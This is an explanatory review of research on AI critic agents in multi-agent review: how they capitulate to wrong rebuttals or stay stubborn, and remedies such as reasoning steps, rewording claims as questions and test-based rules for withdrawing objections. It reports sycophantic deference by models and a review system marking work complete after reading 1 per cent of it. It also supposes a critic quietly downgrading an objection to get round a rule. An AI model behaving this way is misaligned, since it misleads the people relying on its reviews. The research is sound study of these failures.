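The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. Twenty of its 30 reviews in that run were in English, and the program that checked them looked partly for Korean keywords. The paper's single author also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the original output. But the comparison includes Claude's best run, and its results varied from 29 to 56 errors per run.

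The kind of work mattered too. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code (F1 of 40.7 against 37.2) but much lower on the tutorials (24.5 against 42.1). A team might gain less from using a second model for its research code than for its written report.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested reviews between coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 8 of 20 tasks, the reviewer made at least one point that would substantially improve the answer, according to a Claude Opus 5 judge. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent. There were no same-company reviews for comparison, and the authors never replied to the reviewers. (Xu also develops the software that the study tested.)

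Xu and Chen also found that an early version of their system could record a review as completed even when the reviewer had received as little as 1 per cent of the material and replied that nothing was wrong. Such failures could make one kind of critic seem to raise fewer objections, so anyone comparing same-model and mixed critics needs to rule them out.

A critic on another model also makes its own mistakes, and it shouldn't hold out on those. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports 1,995 unmatched criticisms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, and an automatic keyword check attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. If the author replies with a link to the tool's documentation, the critic should drop the objection.

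## What helps a critic keep valid objections and still drop wrong ones?

Many remedies make a model harder to talk out of a right answer, but most also make it harder to correct when it is wrong. Before adopting one, a developer needs to know how many valid objections it saves, how many wrong ones the critic still keeps, and what resources it requires.

Shapira and colleagues measured part of the trade-off between keeping valid objections and dropping wrong ones. They gave current Claude and GPT models system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy towards the user. The models then adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, but also fewer from experts, textbooks and tools, which the prompts didn't mention. The more a prompt reduced adoption of the user's suggestions, the more it reduced adoption of suggestions from these other sources (correlation 0.87). The correlation was 0.90 in two small open-weight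 models, where the researchers also tried adjusting their activations.

The two reductions can be highly correlated and still differ in size. A prompt that cut deference to users by 40 points and to reliable sources by 10 might still be worth using. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so some of the lost deference did no harm. But it seems hard to reduce deference to users without also reducing deference to reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open-weight models, the models kept most of their other abilities but became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

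Instructing a model not to be sycophantic doesn't reliably protect its right answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that the effect of such an instruction varied across the models Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao.

### Changing what the critic sees

A system could save the critic's reasoning before the author replies, then show it again when the critic decides whether to withdraw an objection. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested something similar on models that answer questions about images. For answers that had become wrong under pressure from a user, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with correct reasoning it had written without pressure, kept the user's message, and asked for only a final answer.

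On a set of visual mathematics problems, 79.2 per cent of the answers became correct again. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered in almost every case, and GPT-5.4 mini recovered in half. The method worked much less well on pathology images, where the mistakes came more from misreading the image and deferring to the user than from faulty reasoning.

The test restored only correct reasoning, but a critic's saved reasoning may be wrong. Wrong reasoning could make the critic resist correction, as a faulty derivation did to a model in Huang and Zhang's experiment. A saved judgement would probably be more useful if it also included what evidence would overturn it.

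Another option is to show the objection and the reply side by side to a fresh instance of the critic's model. In Kim and Khashabi's quiz experiment, this protected right answers only slightly more than wrong ones. The method requires one extra model call and gives a small net benefit if the two kinds of error are equally common and serious.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how wording affects sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two of those models scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored near zero, while those to statements scored higher, especially when the user claimed to be convinced.

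The researchers then compared three remedies. In the two-step version, one model rewrote the user's statement as a question and a second model answered only the question. In the one-step version, the same model did both. The third remedy was an instruction to reply "without being sycophantic". The estimates imply that the two-step version cut the odds of exceeding any given sycophancy score by a factor of 5.4, the one-step version by a factor of 2.6, and the instruction by a factor of 1.9.

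In the data leak example, a separate model could rewrite "We removed duplicates, so there is no leak" as "Does removing duplicates rule out a leak between the training and test files?" The critic would then get a question about the argument instead of an assertion that its objection is wrong. The rewrite has to keep the author's evidence, though. If the author attached a script's output and the critic saw only "Is there a leak?", it would lose its best reason to concede.

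None of the 40 questions had a right answer, so the experiment measured neither capitulation nor stubbornness. It also used single messages, so there was no earlier answer to keep or drop. Dubois and colleagues recommend testing whether recasting preserves factual accuracy.

### Does reasoning help?

One possible remedy is to ask a critic to think before it decides. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, counting both how often models abandoned right answers and how often they kept wrong ones. Four small models from 2024 or earlier answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answered again after reading one-line answers from six scripted peers, who gave no reasons.

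The models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their right answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong one, and corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong answers when all six peers gave the right one. The claim in the paper's title is based on a comparison with a split group, in which three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer. Compared with that group, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 points, and unanimous right peers raised the rate of helpful changes by 19 points.

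The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already had the most votes in the split group. When the peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones, so it was no easier to mislead than to correct. The other three models were easier to mislead than to correct, by 13 to 21 percentage points. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may partly reflect question difficulty, since models tend to give wrong answers to harder questions.

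Step-by-step reasoning reduced how often models abandoned a right answer when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one, from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent. The 63.9 figure is slightly higher because it includes trials in which one peer had a title such as "team leader". But reasoning also made the models less likely to accept a correction. When a model's first reasoning had led to a wrong answer, that reasoning stayed in the conversation, and the model tended to stick to it.

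Qu and colleagues also tried adding a final step in which the models reviewed the conversation and revised their answers if necessary. With this step, the models gave up fewer of their right answers when all their peers were wrong (41.2 per cent, down from 63.9), but they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers when all their peers were right (33.4 per cent, down from 52.7). They often just returned to their first answer.

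Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the critic's initial objections are right. The table applies those rates to two invented lists of 100 objections.

| | Valid objections kept | Wrong objections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 70 valid and 30 wrong, no reflection | 25 | 14 |
| 70 valid and 30 wrong, with reflection | 41 | 20 |
| 30 valid and 70 wrong, no reflection | 11 | 33 |
| 30 valid and 70 wrong, with reflection | 18 | 47 |

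With reflection, a critic keeps 16 more valid objections and 6 more wrong ones on the list with the larger share of valid objections. On the other list, it keeps 7 more valid objections and 14 more wrong ones. Developers should therefore measure how many of a critic's objections are valid before adding a step that makes it less likely to drop them.

Other evidence on reasoning is more favourable. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones, and Huang and Zhang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are consistent with this. Qu and colleagues tested small models and showed them only six answers, without explanations, while a critic usually gets an argument it can examine.

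### Changing how agents treat one another

Prompting agents on how to handle disagreement has also had uneven results. A prompt that rewarded only correct answers did not stop debaters from abandoning them, and changing personas or mixing base models did not consistently help in the debates described earlier.

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) presents a system that rewrites prompts during a discussion, based on how the agents interact, to stop agents from reinforcing one another's answers without examining them. In tests with three models on six sets of reasoning problems, the system was more accurate than single agents and other multi-agent methods.

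Accuracy could have risen because the agents kept more right answers or because they accepted more good corrections, and the gain alone doesn't show which.

The system may also save money by shortening debates, since Pitre and colleagues found that sycophancy made debates take more rounds to reach consensus. Agents that give in easily may still take longer to agree because, when two of them adopt each other's answers at the same time, they only swap positions and need another round.

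Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, told models how sycophantic their peers were. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether a user's answer to a multiple-choice question was right. They then read one another's verdicts over several rounds and could change their own. In one version, the prompt also labelled each peer on a scale from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how often that model had endorsed a user's wrong answer on a separate set of 250 questions.

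The best set of labels raised the accuracy of the majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points and the accuracy of the weakest model, Llama 3B, by 22 points. The same labels raised majority accuracy by 14 points on 15 new subjects. Someone has to score the models first, but the labels then add only a few lines to the prompt.

However, the user was wrong every time, so an agent that always disagreed would have scored 100 per cent. The prompt's explanation of the labels also mentioned "the user's incorrect stance", a hint missing from the prompt without labels. Some of the improvement may have come from this hint, because random labels with a similar explanation also generally reduced sycophancy, though by less than the real ones.

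The equivalent for a critic would be a note that the author's past rebuttals were often misleading. The note would probably help the critic keep valid objections, but the experiment can't show whether it would also make the critic reject good rebuttals. To test this, Kasprova and colleagues would have to repeat the experiment with a user who is right about half the time.

### When the author ignores the critic

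Even if a critic keeps a valid objection, the author may not act on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its main tests used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, in every role.

The study compared two kinds of team. In one, a pipeline, a planner broke the problem into parts, a solver wrote an answer, and a reviewer either approved it or sent it back. In the other, an open discussion, three equal agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. An evaluator with access to the reference answers then checked each submission, and a team that failed could try again.

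The open discussion solved more problems, although its warnings were less precise:

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers left alone after a false warning | 92% | 71% |

When the solver's initial answer was wrong, the pipeline did not act on the available criticism in 48.8 per cent of cases, compared with 26.2 per cent for the open discussion. In one problem, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one.

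The approval rule explains part of the gap. In the open discussion, an answer can't go forward while any agent objects, so useful criticism nearly always forces a change. But the change often doesn't fix the answer. If the repair rate covers the same useful criticisms as the row above it, about 31 per cent of changes in the open discussion led to a right answer, compared with 15 per cent in the pipeline. The pipeline would then have repaired fewer errors even if its solver had changed its answers just as often after criticism.

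The last row shows the cost of a team that responds readily to criticism. Out of 100 warnings, the pipeline would fix about 4 wrong answers and alter 1 right one. The open discussion would fix about 18 and alter 10. It comes out ahead unless altering a right answer is more than one and a half times as bad as leaving a wrong one. (This assumes that all valid warnings count as useful criticism and that no altered answer recovers before submission.)

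The open discussion generated more text than the pipeline but called the evaluator less often, 1.35 times per problem against 2.19. A single agent that retried after failing used the least compute per solved problem. On the easiest problems, teams were at most about 2 points more accurate than the single agent. On harder ones, the pipeline gained 10 to 16 points over it and the open discussion gained 14 to 20.

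Yang, Jiang and colleagues then changed how the reviewer's criticism reached the pipeline's solver. One version required the solver to acknowledge the criticism explicitly. Another placed the criticism in the solver's working context, the text it uses to write its next answer.

| | Original pipeline | Forced acknowledgement | Criticism in working context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 85.2% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
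| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |
| Criticism ignored when the initial answer was wrong | 48.8% | 79.2% | 69.8% |

Forcing the solver to acknowledge criticism lowered accuracy and made it act on criticism less often. The solver could acknowledge the criticism without changing its answer. Placing the criticism in the working context worked better than forced acknowledgement on all three measures, and the solver also solved slightly more problems than with the original pipeline.

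But that version also ignored criticism more often than the original pipeline. If acting on criticism were the main cause of accuracy, that version should have solved fewer problems, so something else about the change must have helped. The researchers accept that the direct measures did not all improve, and they describe the evidence as "directional rather than causal". The pipeline and the open discussion also differ in who sees the current answer, how the agents talk and who must approve. The results also cannot show whether the solver failed to take in the criticism or trusted its own reasoning more.

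In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise (88.1 against 72.2 per cent), but the solver again changed its answer much less often after useful criticism (9.2 against 74.2 per cent). However, the overall ranking of the designs changed, so a team's response to criticism isn't enough to predict which design will do best.

This experiment had no rebuttals for the reviewer to answer, but it still shows why developers shouldn't judge a critic only by whether it keeps its objections. If the author alone decides what to submit, a critic that never capitulates may change very little. A system could block the result while an objection is unresolved, as the approval rule did, but then a stubborn critic could delay good work indefinitely.

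### Rules for withdrawing an objection

A system that lets objections block a result needs a fair way to close them. One option is to let the critic withdraw an objection only after a check that doesn't depend on either agent's word, such as a rerun or a test. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend, but did not test, having a model look for concrete evidence for and against each answer before changing its own.

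None of the studies described so far compares critics that need independent evidence to withdraw an objection with critics that may withdraw freely. *DIAGPaper*'s stopping rules come closest, but they allow evidence from the manuscript itself, and testing the author agent as a whole doesn't isolate the rules' effect.

Forced acknowledgement failed in the experiments because words alone could satisfy it, so a rule that asks the critic only to "explain why the rebuttal is convincing" could fail in the same way. The system should also run the test itself. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. Script output pasted by an author could influence a critic in the same way, even if nobody ran the script.

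For the data leak, the rule might work like this:

1. When it raises the objection, the critic names a test that would settle it: match the training and test files by patient number, ignoring dates, and count the shared patients.
2. The author may argue against the objection or propose a better test, but its reply can't close the objection.
3. A separate program plants some altered training records in a copy of the test file and checks whether the test finds them. It then runs the test on the original files.
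4. If the test finds the planted records but no matches in the original files, the critic withdraws the objection. If it finds real matches, the objection stands. If nobody can run an adequate test, the objection goes to a person as unresolved.

"We removed duplicates" would never get past the second step. A test that finds no matches would count for more, but how much more depends on how many real leaks it can catch. Suppose the critic is 80 per cent sure of the leak, the test catches a share $d$ of such leaks, and clean files produce no matches 95 per cent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the critic's confidence should be

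$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{no matches}) = \frac{0.8\,(1-d)}{0.8\,(1-d) + 0.2 \times 0.95}$$

If a search for exact copies finds nothing but would catch only half of such leaks, the critic's confidence is still 68 per cent, so it should keep its objection. Its confidence would fall to 17 per cent if the test caught 95 per cent of them. The break-even point is a test that catches about 76 per cent. The planted records give a rough estimate of $d$, the share of leaks a test catches, if they resemble the copies in a real leak.

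The rule's main weakness is that it can make a critic stubborn instead of too quick to give in when evidence is hard to get. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample, developers answered 64 objections with project details the agent couldn't see. A strict rule would have kept all 64 open, although many of those developers were presumably right. Sending such cases to a person avoids a false verdict but uses up the time that automation was supposed to save.

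Comparing two files takes seconds, but repeating a long training run can take days, so a team might require reruns only for objections that could overturn the main result. No test can settle some objections, such as a complaint that the paper compares its method with too few others. For those, having a fresh instance read both arguments is probably better than requiring a test.

The rule also has to cover changes in severity. Otherwise, a critic that isn't allowed to withdraw its objection about a data leak could downgrade it to a minor concern, and the result would be accepted without anyone comparing the files.
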